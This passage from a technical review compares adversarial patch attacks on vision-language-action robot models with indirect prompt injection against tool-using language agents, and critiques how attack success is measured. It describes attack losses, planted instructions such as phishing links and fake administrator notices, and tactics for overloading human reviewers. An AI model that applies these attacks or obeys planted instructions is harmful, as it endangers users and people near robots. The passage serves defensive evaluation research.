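5. The arm moves, and the camera takes a new image.

Each position or rotation token selects one of 256 equal bins between the smallest and largest allowed values. Neighbouring bins differ by about 0.007, so an attack can change a token without noticeably changing the movement.

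Other VLA models output continuous numbers. π0, for example, uses a method called flow matching to refine random noise into a short sequence of movements, much as a diffusion policy does.

### UADA, UPA and TMA

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA with a coloured patch that covers about 5% of the camera image and stays the same in every frame. Its pixels can take any value, so the attack budget is the patch's area. They compared three losses, each of which the attacker minimises.

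| Attack | Loss | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Action discrepancy (UADA) | Σ (y_soft − y_far)² | Pull each number towards the end of its range farthest from the correct value |
| Position-aware (UPA) | α cos(ŷ, y) + β / ‖ŷ − y‖ | Turn the hand's movement away from the correct direction and increase the error |
| Targeted manipulation (TMA) | −log p(t) | Make the model choose the bin t |

Here y is the correct movement, ŷ is the movement under attack, and y_soft is the average of the bins, weighted by the model's probabilities. Averaging makes the loss depend on how far each bin is from the goal, whereas an ordinary classification loss does not distinguish between wrong bins.

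UADA has an untargeted goal, but its surrogate loss uses a target in every frame. If movements range from −1 to 1 and the correct one is 0.2, the target is −1, full speed in the opposite direction. TMA uses the same target in every frame. Wang, Han and colleagues set it to zero, meaning no movement, so a successful attack also makes most tasks fail.

They tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times. The table gives the percentage of these simulated runs that failed under attacks on the three position numbers. The first figure is for a patch optimised in simulation, and the second is for one optimised on real photographs from the BridgeData V2 robot dataset.

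| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary untargeted loss | 100 / 96.6 | 98.8 / 56.4 | 99.0 / 80.0 | 100 / 82.0 | 99.5 / 78.8 |
| UADA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| UPA | 96.2 / 95.6 | 77.8 / 57.0 | 88.0 / 57.2 | 96.8 / 72.8 | 89.7 / 70.7 |
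| TMA | 100 / 96.4 | 100 / 83.6 | 100 / 74.4 | 100 / 91.8 | 100 / 86.6 |

With simulated images, most of the losses left almost no successful tasks, so they are hard to rank. With real images, the two losses that pull towards a stated value did better than the two that only push away from the correct value.

That ranking may not be reliable. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang et al., 2026) repeated the real-image test with the same base model, dataset and patch area. UADA, UPA and TMA averaged failure rates of only 36% to 38% on OpenVLA, compared with 32% for random noise. Patch placement or the amount of optimisation may explain the difference, but neither paper establishes the cause.

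Larger action errors did not always cause more failures. In the simulated setup, UPA moved the action away from the correct one by 14.5% of the greatest possible distance, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary untargeted loss, but UPA caused fewer failures.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, found a similar split with a textured ball of 3 cm radius placed near the robot. They attacked two models, π0 and RDT, using only the models' outputs. On RDT's easier tasks, a loss that rewarded task failure lowered the success rate by 14.8 percentage points and gave a path deviation of 0.08. A loss that rewarded deviation doubled the deviation to 0.16 but lowered success by only 11.4 points. Both models showed this pattern on easy and hard tasks. Combining these two losses with a third that made the movements jerky lowered success by about 32 points.

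TMA's results give some indirect evidence that the attacker controlled the model's actions. Setting the first position number to zero caused 99.5% of tasks to fail on average, but setting rotation about one axis to zero caused only 67.6% to fail, and 37.4% in the Object suite. Wang, Han and colleagues explain that many tasks don't need that rotation. If the patch had only confused the model, the choice of number should have mattered less.

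On a real arm, a UADA patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials and caused erratic movements.

### DURA and attack precision

In August 2026, Han, Yao and colleagues introduced DURA in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The attack again aims for targeted actions, using a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and is made with an image-generating diffusion model.

1. Encode an ordinary picture in the diffusion model's latent space and add noise until about halfway through the noising process.
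2. Remove a little of the noise, keeping the latent close to the path it would follow without an attack.
3. Shift the latent so that the patch brings the victim's action closer to the target, then return to step 2.

A white-box attacker finds the shift in step 3 by computing gradients through the victim. A black-box attacker tries 2,048 random variations per update and moves towards those that bring the victim's predicted action closest to the target. With 100 updates, one patch takes about 205,000 queries.

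Han and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of trials in which the robot fails its task, whatever it does instead. To measure control, they add attack precision,

AP = (1/N) Σ T_target / T

where N is the number of trials, T is the number of steps in a trial and T_target is the number that match the target action. If a robot fails after 100 steps and matches the target in 20 of them, the trial counts as a full success but has a precision of only 20%.

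The table gives averages for OpenVLA over the four LIBERO suites. The target in the precision test was to stay still.

| Condition | Task failure | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary picture as the patch | 39.5% | Not reported |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 82.0% |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0% | 67.3% |

White-box DURA made every task fail in every suite, but its precision ranged from 61% to 99%, a variation that the failure rate doesn't show. The failure rate also makes weak attacks look more effective than they are. A black-box version of TMA reached a failure rate of 42.3%, barely higher than the rate with an ordinary picture.

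The increase in precision from 25% to 82% is good evidence that the patch makes the robot stay still. Han and colleagues also conclude that optimising the patch, rather than just inserting one, causes the freezing, but their precision test doesn't establish this because it only compares DURA with no patch. Any patch that disrupts the model might leave the robot stuck, and a stuck robot keeps adding motionless steps until time runs out. Measuring precision with the ordinary picture and with a UADA patch would separate freezing caused by the target from freezing caused by general disruption. A harder test would also use a target that a disrupted robot is unlikely to match by accident, such as moving steadily in one direction.

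Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. In another demonstration, a patch made the arm move forward. The repeated stopping and starting suggests much more control than a single failed task would, but Han and colleagues give no success rate over repeated trials and no comparison with an ordinary printed picture.

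Attack precision counts matching steps, so it doesn't show whether the robot achieved something the attacker wanted. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of success for an attack that changes only the instruction's text. In one example, the original task is to put a bowl on the stove, and the attacker wants it on the plate. The attack succeeds only if the bowl ends up on the plate and the original task fails. The attacker isn't allowed to write the new task into the instruction.

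### Attacks on embeddings and attention

Other attacks leave the action out of the loss and disrupt how the model represents the scene. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced EDPA, a patch attack that needs only the model's encoders. One loss makes it hard to match each image embedding with the clean embedding from the same position. Another changes how closely the image embeddings match the words of the instruction.

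Xu and colleagues compared EDPA with UADA and UPA on OpenVLA, using the same suites and patch size. All tasks failed under EDPA and about 97% failed under each of the other two, so there was again little room for a difference. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA's vision encoder to resist EDPA patches. Failure rates fell to 66% for EDPA and 61% for UPA, but only to 78% for UADA. UADA's action loss therefore did more damage to the defended model, though the comparison favours UADA because they trained the encoder to resist only EDPA patches.

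*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses PGD to make a faint perturbation for each frame instead of a fixed patch. The attack maximises the same cosine measure of corruption as the attack on LingBot-VA's imagined futures, but applies it to the image embeddings after the projector. At ε = 4/255, OpenVLA failed 90.7% of its tasks with four PGD steps and all of them with six, compared with about 25% under random noise. At ε = 2/255 it failed only 39%, but that attack took only two steps, which may explain some of the difference.

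ADVLA also uses the vision encoder's attention map, which shows the parts of the image the encoder relies on most. After four steps at 4/255, concentrating the changes on the 10% of the image with the most attention gave a failure rate of 91.4%, slightly higher than the rate from changing the whole image.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues list UADA beside ADVLA because both reached 100%, but the two attacks work under different constraints. UADA uses a single conspicuous patch for all frames, which took about 15 hours to optimise. ADVLA's perturbation is faint and takes about 0.06 seconds per step to compute, but the attacker has to compute a new one for every frame and insert it into the camera feed.

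Attackers can also optimise where the model directs its attention. An attack in *VLAGuard* (2026) makes the model attend to the patch when it chooses actions, so that the relevant objects have less influence. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks models that refine their movements from noise, by maximising the change in the refinement steps. Its stated goal is any task failure, not a particular behaviour.

Fu and colleagues' VLA-Hijack is an untargeted attack that makes a targeted change to the model's representation of the image. They argue that a VLA model has to find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so the loss for their patch has two parts. The first pushes the image embeddings away from their clean values, especially where the model's attention is highest, which is often the arm. The second pulls the patch's own embeddings towards those of words such as "robot" and "claw"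 and of the real arm.

Several results support the focus on the arm. Patches optimised with UADA or EDPA often come to resemble robot joints, although neither method optimises for this. Pasting a plain picture of an arm into the image raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate to 66%, compared with 27% for noise. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports the most direct test, in which the attacker had to keep the embeddings of the robot close to their clean values. As that constraint grew stronger, UADA's success fell to about the level of a noise patch. An attack that optimises an action loss can thus owe much of its success to disturbing the model's representation of the robot.

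None of this shows that an attacker can control the robot. EDPA, ADVLA and VLA-Hijack all report failure rates, and a patch that hides the arm could cause many different mistakes. If the model mistook the patch for its hand, moving the patch to the left of an object should make the arm move right, and moving it to the right of the object should reverse the movement. Fu and colleagues do not report such a test.

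### Transfer to unseen models

If an attacker has to optimise the patch on a stand-in model, attacks on image representations should transfer better to the target model than attacks that use action losses. The action losses in UADA and TMA depend on how OpenVLA divides movements into bins, whereas many VLA models represent images in similar ways.

We can't test this by comparing numbers from different papers, because even the control results differ. Random-noise patches of about the same size made OpenVLA fail 28% of LIBERO tasks in Wang, Han and colleagues' experiments and 47% in Xu and colleagues'. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, measured a 51% failure rate with randomly placed patches. A plain grey square did just as much harm in that study, so most of the damage probably came from covering part of the scene.

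In a matched comparison, Fu and colleagues optimised patches of equal size on the OpenVLA model for the Spatial suite and tested them on 11 other models. The table averages those models' failure rates by family.

| Patch | Other OpenVLA models (3) | UniVLA (4) | CronusVLA (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 33.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of an arm | 44.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
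| UPA | 46.7% | 11.4% | 10.8% |
| TMA | 72.8% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| UADA | 96.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |

VLA-Hijack's overall lead over UADA (61.6% to 37.5%) comes mostly from its results on UniVLA. UADA transferred almost as well as VLA-Hijack between OpenVLA models, which makes sense because those models all use the same action bins. Neither attack had much effect on CronusVLA, which reads several frames and outputs continuous actions.

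This is good evidence that VLA-Hijack transfers better than the action losses, but weaker evidence for representation losses in general. Fu and colleagues did not compare it with EDPA or a plain embedding distance. In their ablation, the attack lost much of its effect on UniVLA without the words or the image of an arm, so making the patch resemble an arm may matter as much as disturbing the embeddings.

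UniVLA and OpenVLA are also both fine-tuned versions of Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model that answers questions about images. Pang and colleagues optimised patches on such base models without access to any VLA model. The patches caused substantial failures in some VLA models fine-tuned from them, especially on tasks that required locating an object precisely. The effect nearly vanished when fine-tuning had changed the shared representation a lot, or when the model refined its actions over several steps.

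Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They optimised EDPA patches on the base version of each model and tested them on the fine-tuned versions. The average failure rate was 75% for OpenVLA but only 24% for π0, and noise alone gave π0 a failure rate of 19%. Patches optimised on π0's fine-tuned version raised its failure rate to 46%, so weak transfer explains part of the 24% result. They did not run UADA or UPA on π0, so the results don't show whether action losses would have done worse than EDPA.

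Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. If a matrix A approximately converts one model's image features into another's, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − e

where Δz is the change in features on the attacker's model, Δg is the change on the victim, σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction, and e limits the error in the conversion. In their measurements, a linear conversion explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. The bound is useful only when σ is well above zero and e is small. It also covers only the size of the change in features, not its effect on the action.

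Han and colleagues tested Lu, Yu and colleagues' attack on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. The transferred patch caused 26% of tasks to fail, compared with 21% for an ordinary picture. Black-box DURA caused all tasks to fail, but it could query the victim directly. An attacker with that access can avoid the transfer problem by optimising the victim's actions.

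## Tool-using language agents: failed tasks or the attacker's task completed

A language agent is a language model that works in a loop and uses software tools, for example to read email, open web pages or make payments. An attacker can write down what they want the agent to do, whereas a patch in a robot's camera image has to shift the numbers that a model computes from pixels.

1. The model reads the user's task and descriptions of the available tools.
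2. It chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the address of a web page.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads.
4. The model reads everything so far, then either calls another tool or answers the user.

The attack usually enters at step 3. Emails, web pages and reviews often come from strangers, and the model has no formal way to separate this text from the user's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in such a source, hoping the model will follow it.

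The main limit on attacks against tool-using language agents is where the attacker can write, rather than a pixel budget. The attacker doesn't have to work out the steps, because the agent plans the attacker's task itself, as LeWorldModel's planner does when given a false goal.

### Two scores for the same episode

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. Pairing each user task with every attacker task in the same setting gave 629 test cases, and the version used in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949. Ordinary code checks the results, because planted text could also mislead a language model judge.

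The benchmark reports how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it completes the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues define the untargeted attack success rate as the share of attacked cases in which the agent fails the user's task. The targeted rate is the share in which it completes the attacker's task.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice, but text on the web page tells the agent to send her a phishing link. The score for whether the user's task failed can then differ from the score for whether the attacker's task was completed.

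| What Alice receives | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | No | No |
| Summary and link | No | Yes |
| Link only | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes | No |

By the stated definition, the user's task counts as completed only if there are no harmful side effects, which would rule out the second row. In practice, many episodes count as successes for both the user and the attacker. If the user's task succeeds in a share U of episodes and the attacker's in a share A, both succeed in a share of at least U + A − 1. In the Slack tests in *Kairos* (2026), GPT-4.1 completed 60.0% of user tasks and 88.6% of attacker tasks, so at least 48.6% of episodes count as successes for both.

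*SkillHarm* (2026) measured this overlap directly for attacks hidden in skills, which are add-on packages for agents. When the attack succeeded, the user's task also succeeded in 48.1% of runs for one type of attack and 37.9% for another. An attack is harder to notice when the user still gets what they asked for. Both AgentDojo scores miss some attacks, such as the one in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), which makes an agent call a tool repeatedly and run up costs while still completing the user's task.

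### Models that rank differently

A failed user task is weak evidence of an attack's effect because the agent might have failed anyway, so the table also shows how far the agent's success rate fell from its rate without an attack. The first six rows are the original 2024 results. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are 2025 leaderboard results listed on the *AgentDojo* page of Inspect Evals, a test library from the UK's AI Security Institute. The GPT-4.1 figures come from *Kairos*.

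| Model | User's task, no attack | User's task, under attack | Drop (points) | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 16 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 9 | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 14 | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 19 | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 27 | 33.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 77.3% | 11 | 7.3% |
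| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 59.8% | 23 | 47.0% |

GPT-4o completed the attacker's task more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but attacks reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on the user's tasks by more. Llama 3 completed the attacker's task less often than GPT-4o but did much worse on the user's tasks. Command-R+ almost never completed the attacker's task, but it failed three quarters of the user's tasks even without an attack.

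In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often fail at the attacker's task too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not fit that pattern, and several later models resist the benchmark's standard attack almost completely. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models from that year never completed the attacker's task in 20 banking cases, although they attempted some of the tool calls the attacker wanted.

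The attacker's success rate is also less stable than the user's. When Inspect Evals reran GPT-4o in its own version of the benchmark, the user's success rate under attack was 49.4%, close to the original, but the attacker's was only 31.4%.

Moving the planted text can also change how models rank by attacker success. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised attacker success on Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6% and lowered it on GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%. Across the 13 models tested, 35 of the 78 pairs changed order.

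### Defences that stop the attacker and the user

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested defences on GPT-4o.

| Defence | User's task, under attack | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 67% | 28% |
| Choose the necessary tools before reading any outside text | 56% | 7.5% |
| Stop if a detector flags planted text | 21% | 8% |

Of the defenses, repeating the request best helped the agent complete the user's task, and restricting the tools best stopped it from completing the attacker's. The detector was almost as good at stopping the attacker, but it ended the user's task whenever it raised an alarm. An attacker who only wants the user's task to fail would therefore have the most success against the detector.

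Newer tests show the same trade-off between blocking attacks and completing users' tasks. In *Kairos*, a detector cut attacker success on GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 9.5%, but it also cut completion of users' tasks under attack from 59.8% to 24.0%. Much of this loss came from false alarms, since task completion without an attack also fell from 82.7% to 40.1%. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the standard attack's success on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced task completion without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. An attack that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

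The two scores can also rank training methods differently. *CorrGRPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model in two ways and tested each version on 390 attacked cases. One version never completed the attacker's task and completed 66.9% of the user's tasks. The other completed 1.5% of the attacker's tasks and 84.4% of the user's. An agent with no recorded attacker successes may also fail to act for the user. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), such agents often put off payments when the instructions were incomplete.

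Asking a person to approve blocked actions can recover some of the lost success on user tasks. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), strict rules lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on these tasks by 13.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. However, an attacker can then try to overload the people approving actions.

### JevAdvBench: wrong decisions and human review

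*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests typed decision models, which return a yes-or-no probability, one of several options or a level on a scale instead of text. One such model, Jev, can choose a web agent's next action. Services often carry out decisions automatically when the model's confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to human reviewers. The paper treats overloading these reviewers as a separate attack goal.

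The attacker may want any wrong decision, a particular wrong decision, or confidence low enough to send the case to review. Hu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of edit on 862 questions. For most kinds, a language model proposed changes and used Jev's answers to improve them. They counted only questions that Jev normally answers correctly, and used language models to remove edits that changed the correct answer. When they repeated unaltered questions, Jev answered incorrectly only 0.17% of the time.

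The table gives results for eight of the edits and for all 12 together. The last two columns use a confidence threshold of 0.8 and are calculated from the published rates.

| Edit | Any wrong decision | Chosen wrong decision | Sent to review | Wrong and carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to change the task | 92.0% | 92.2% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Fake notice from an administrator | 86.1% | 86.7% | 67.9% | 30.7% |
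| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 71.0% | 66.7% | 27.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 65.6% | 58.5% | 23.4% |
| Someone else's opinion | 57.5% | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15.3% |
| Command attached to a wrong option | 21.1% | 19.8% | 55.2% | 0.8% |
| Character changes | 24.1% | – | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Paraphrase | 8.0% | – | 14.2% | 0.4% |
| All 12 edits | 46.3% | 64.5% | 41.3% | 13.8% |

The second column includes only multiple-choice questions and edits that aim for a particular answer, which is why 64.5% can exceed 46.3%. The last two columns leave out yes-or-no questions because Jev gives no separate confidence for them.

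In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can create per day, and Jev must identify the kind of answer they need. The correct option is "limit". A flawed argument changed Jev's choice to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96, high enough that a service would have acted on it. Someone else's opinion led to the same wrong choice, but with a confidence below 0.5, so a person would have reviewed it.

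The best edit depends on the attacker's goal. Attaching a command to a wrong option caused slightly fewer wrong decisions than changing characters, but sent twice as many cases to human review. Without an attack, only 0.6% of the comparable cases would have gone to review. Attaching a command almost never got a wrong decision past the threshold.

None of the searches was designed to trigger human review, so these figures may understate what a dedicated attack could do. On multiple-choice questions, the search tries to increase a wrong answer's lead over the correct one and stops once the lead reaches 0.1. A lead that small can leave Jev uncertain, which sends the case to a person. An attacker could instead search for a near tie to trigger more reviews, or keep searching until Jev was confidently wrong.

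Models also fail in different ways. When Hu and colleagues reused the edits they had found for Jev on other decision models, Kev-4B sent 49.0% of cases to review and took a wrong automatic action in 2.5%. Decider-4B sent 21.5% to review and took a wrong automatic action in 33.3%. Which model is safer depends on whether extra reviews or wrong actions would harm the service more.

A stricter threshold helps prevent wrong actions but sends more cases to human reviewers. At a threshold of 0.99, Jev sent 62.3% of attacked cases to a person, and 7.9% of the decisions it still made automatically were wrong. The overall rate of 46.3% excludes edits that Hu and colleagues removed, and falls to 32.3% if those edits count as failed attacks.

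### When the attacker can name the target

As in the braking example, an image attacker usually has to shift the model's output further to get one particular action than to get any change in action. With text, the attacker can ask for the harmful action by name, so success depends on whether the model complies.

In the most direct test, reported in the appendix to *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti and colleagues tried several texts meant only to make the agent stop, including simple requests and false legal warnings. On the model tested, the attack that gave the agent another task made it fail the user's task about as often as these texts did, or more often, so an attacker would have gained nothing by giving up the specific goal.

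Their comparison of four ways to word the planted text also supports this. With the three weaker wordings, GPT-4o completed the attacker's task in 4% to 6% of cases and failed the user's task in 31% to 33%. It already failed 31% without an attack, so counting every failure as a success for the untargeted attack would greatly overstate its effect. With the strongest wording, GPT-4o completed the attacker's task in 47.7% of cases, but the user's failure rate rose by only 19 percentage points. That wording asks the agent to return to the user's task afterwards, which helps to explain the smaller rise in failures.

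In JevAdvBench, the command attached to a wrong option allows a fair comparison of targeted and untargeted success because it applies only to multiple-choice questions. It caused a wrong decision 21.1% of the time and the attacker's chosen one 19.8% of the time, so requiring a particular answer lowered the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. CLM, which compares text representations and doesn't follow instructions, is the exception. Edits caused wrong decisions in 34.5% of its cases overall, but targeted edits produced the chosen answer in only 24.3% of its multiple-choice cases. Naming a target seems to help only when the model follows instructions in the text.

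Models that resist planted instructions may instead be easier to disrupt than to control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on users' tasks fell 11 points under attack, but it completed the attacker's task in only 7.3% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues tested their purely disruptive texts on GPT-4o, so a similar test on newer models would help settle this.

Targeted attacks succeed much more often for some attacker tasks than for others. GPT-4o completed 92% of attacker tasks in the Slack setting, but never completed a travel task that required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal information. It often did only one of the two. Success also depends on the user's request. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

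The ranking of models by vulnerability can also reverse when the attacker's goal changes. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran 60 attacks per model for each of two goals. When the goal was to make the model reveal a secret, attackers succeeded 30 times against Claude Opus 4.6, 6 times against GPT-5.4 and 3 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the goal was to make the model accept invented authority, they succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude.

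## How attack success is measured

Researchers have scored the attacks described so far in at least seven ways, and the same attack can look strong by one measure and weak by another. Untargeted attacks score well when any failure counts as success, but measuring a targeted attack's precision requires checking what the agent did.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Objective it favours |
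|---|---|---|---|
| Return drop | Reward lost over an episode | How the agent lost it: standing still and crashing can cost the same | Minimising return |
| Task-failure rate | Episodes in which the agent does not complete its task | What the agent did instead, and harm done while completing the task | Any loss that disrupts the agent |
| Action or displacement error | Distance from the clean action, or from a reference path | Whether the deviation hurt anyone | Maximising action or planning error |
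| Latent distance | Change in an encoding or an imagined future | Whether the action changed at all | Representation divergence |
| Distance to a target | How close an action, state or encoding came to the attacker's choice | Whether coming closer had any effect | Minimising that distance |
| Target reached | Trials that end in the chosen state or behaviour | Other harm, including harmful near misses | Targeted attacks |
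| Unsafe-outcome rate | Trials that end in a specified harmful event | Other kinds of harm, and usually severity | Losses that describe the event |

Directed failure is a lenient version of "target reached" in which the block only has to end nearer the false goal than the true one. Attack precision applies the same idea to single steps.

The right measure depends on what the attacker wants. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues classify attackers' objectives as integrity violation, targeted unsafe behaviour, hazard concealment, plan-ranking manipulation, availability degradation, information extraction or persistent compromise. The table lacks measures for some of these. An attack on availability, for instance, succeeds when a safety gate keeps stopping the robot, even if the robot never makes a wrong move. Plan-ranking manipulation fits the list less well because it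 describes a method. TRAP, for example, tries to reorder imagined futures in order to lower the return.

Latent distance measures only a change inside the model. Some unsafe-outcome rates, such as DERAIL's collision rates, describe plans but can be mistaken for evidence about behaviour.

### Scoring an attack on its own loss

An attack usually does well on the quantity it optimises. Measuring success by that quantity is harmless if it is the attacker's goal, as it is for a network trained to minimise return, but misleading if it is only a surrogate loss. For example, one verifier rejected every corrupted future by checking the same similarity that the attack had lowered.

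Another result from Chen and colleagues shows that an attack's measured effect depends heavily on where it is measured. At ε = 0.1, their attack on LingBot-VA changed the imagined future by 0.198 but the encoding of the current frame by only 0.008. They conclude that the attack specifically exploits the imagined future. But the attack was designed to change the imagined future, so a larger change there is partly expected. They don't report how much random noise changes the current-frame encoding, which would show whether ordinary disturbances also grow between the current frame and the imagined future.

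DERAIL has a milder version of the problem. Bouzidi and colleagues matched each term of its loss to parts of the driving score they later used to evaluate the attack. For example, the braking term rewards abrupt changes of speed, and the comfort measure penalises harsh acceleration. On GTRS-Dense, the share of uncomfortable plans rose from 0.9% to 43.3%, which mostly confirms that the optimiser worked. The rise in collisions is stronger evidence, because no term in the loss refers to another vehicle.

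An independent readout avoids some of this circularity. Bhosikar and colleagues used a separate network to estimate the block's position, with a median error of 1.2 pixels, small enough to detect a 17-pixel displacement. But this network reads the latent state that the attack manipulates, so it can show what the encoding represents but not what the agent will do. To measure the agent's behavior, they used the simulator's record of where the block ended up.

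### A low bar for success

Duan and colleagues count TRAP as successful in any episode whose return falls below the corresponding clean return. A harmless patch should pass this test about half the time, because returns vary between episodes anyway. Their random patch succeeded in 44% to 65% of episodes on DreamerV3's four control tasks and Crafter, although it never lowered the average return there by more than 3.1%.

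The success rate also depends on how much the returns normally vary. On TD-MPC2's cheetah task, a random patch lowered the average return by 9.3% and counted as a success in 90% of episodes. On DreamerV3's dog task, TRAP lowered it by 9.8% but succeeded in only 77.2%. The standard deviation of clean returns is 11% of the mean on the dog task and 4% on the cheetah task, so normal variation hides a drop of this size more often on the dog task.

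A rough calculation reproduces the dog result. The clean return averaged 369 with a standard deviation of 41, and the return under TRAP averaged 330 with a standard deviation of 32. If both follow normal distributions and vary independently, the attacked return will be the lower of the two with probability

Φ((369 − 330) / √(41² + 32²)) ≈ 0.77

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reported rate therefore adds almost nothing to the means and standard deviations.

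One way to correct the measure is to subtract the share of episodes in which the return rose from the share in which it fell, so that a harmless patch would score near zero. Ignoring ties, TRAP would score 54% on the dog task, and the random patches on DreamerV3's control tasks and Crafter would score between −12% and 31%. Another way is to count an attack as successful only if the return falls below the 5th percentile of clean returns, which would happen with a harmless patch only about 5% of the time.

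A lenient success criterion can also hide a real effect. Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in the driving score as a success, and across all driving logs their random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time. On GTRS-Aug, the random patch succeeded 47.8% of the time and the optimised one 50.7%. This negligible difference is consistent with 32 and 34 successes out of 67. Yet the optimised patch raised the collision rate from 2.6% to 9.1%, while the random patch left it at 2.6%.

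### Failures that would have happened anyway

Agents fail without help, and a raw failure rate credits those failures to the attacker. Let f₀ be the failure rate without the attack and f₁ the rate under it. The simplest correction is the difference f₁ − f₀. To compare victims that start from different levels, divide by the successes that the attacker could have destroyed:

(f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

For example, OpenVLA failed 42.3% of its tasks under the black-box version of TMA. It failed 23.5% without a patch, so the attack's total effect was to add 18.8 percentage points, turning 25% of the successes into failures. An ordinary picture used as a patch already raised the failure rate to 39.5%, so optimising the patch added only 2.8 points, turning 5% of the remaining successes into failures.

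A common alternative is to count only the episodes in which the clean agent succeeded, but this can overstate the attack's effect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes without an attack. Under attack, 30 of those 70 fail, while 10 of the other 30 succeed. Total success falls by 20, but the attack appears to have caused 30 failures. A second clean run can show how many of those failures are due to chance. If 10 successes also become failures and 10 failures become successes in that run, chance explains 10 of the 30, and the simple difference of 20 is correct.

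Returns need a lower limit as well as a clean baseline. A percentage drop treats zero as the worst result, which makes no sense in Pong, where the score can fall to −21. A better formula is

(R_clean − R_attack) / (R_clean − R_min)

where R_min is the lowest possible return, or the return of an agent that acts at random. TRAP lowered DreamerV3's Pong score from 20.3 to −13.1, which Duan and colleagues report as a drop of 164.5%. On the corrected scale it is 81%, and the random patch's drop of 151.8% becomes 75%.

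Targeted measures also need to be compared with a baseline, because an agent sometimes does what the attacker wants by accident. OpenVLA already matched the "stay still" target in 25% of steps without a patch. DURA's precision of 82% therefore represents 76% of the possible increase from 25% to 100%.

The corrected figures should appear beside the raw counts. Dividing by a small number of clean successes makes the result unstable, and readers can't detect this from the ratio alone.

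### Controls for a fair comparison

To compare two losses, a researcher has to give both the same perturbation budget, access to the victim, number of optimisation steps and choice of frames. ARB4WM does this well, and Zhang and colleagues averaged each result over 20 runs. Some pairs of attacks cannot be matched this way because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a pixel limit, a query limit and a share of poisoned training data restrict different resources and have no common scale.

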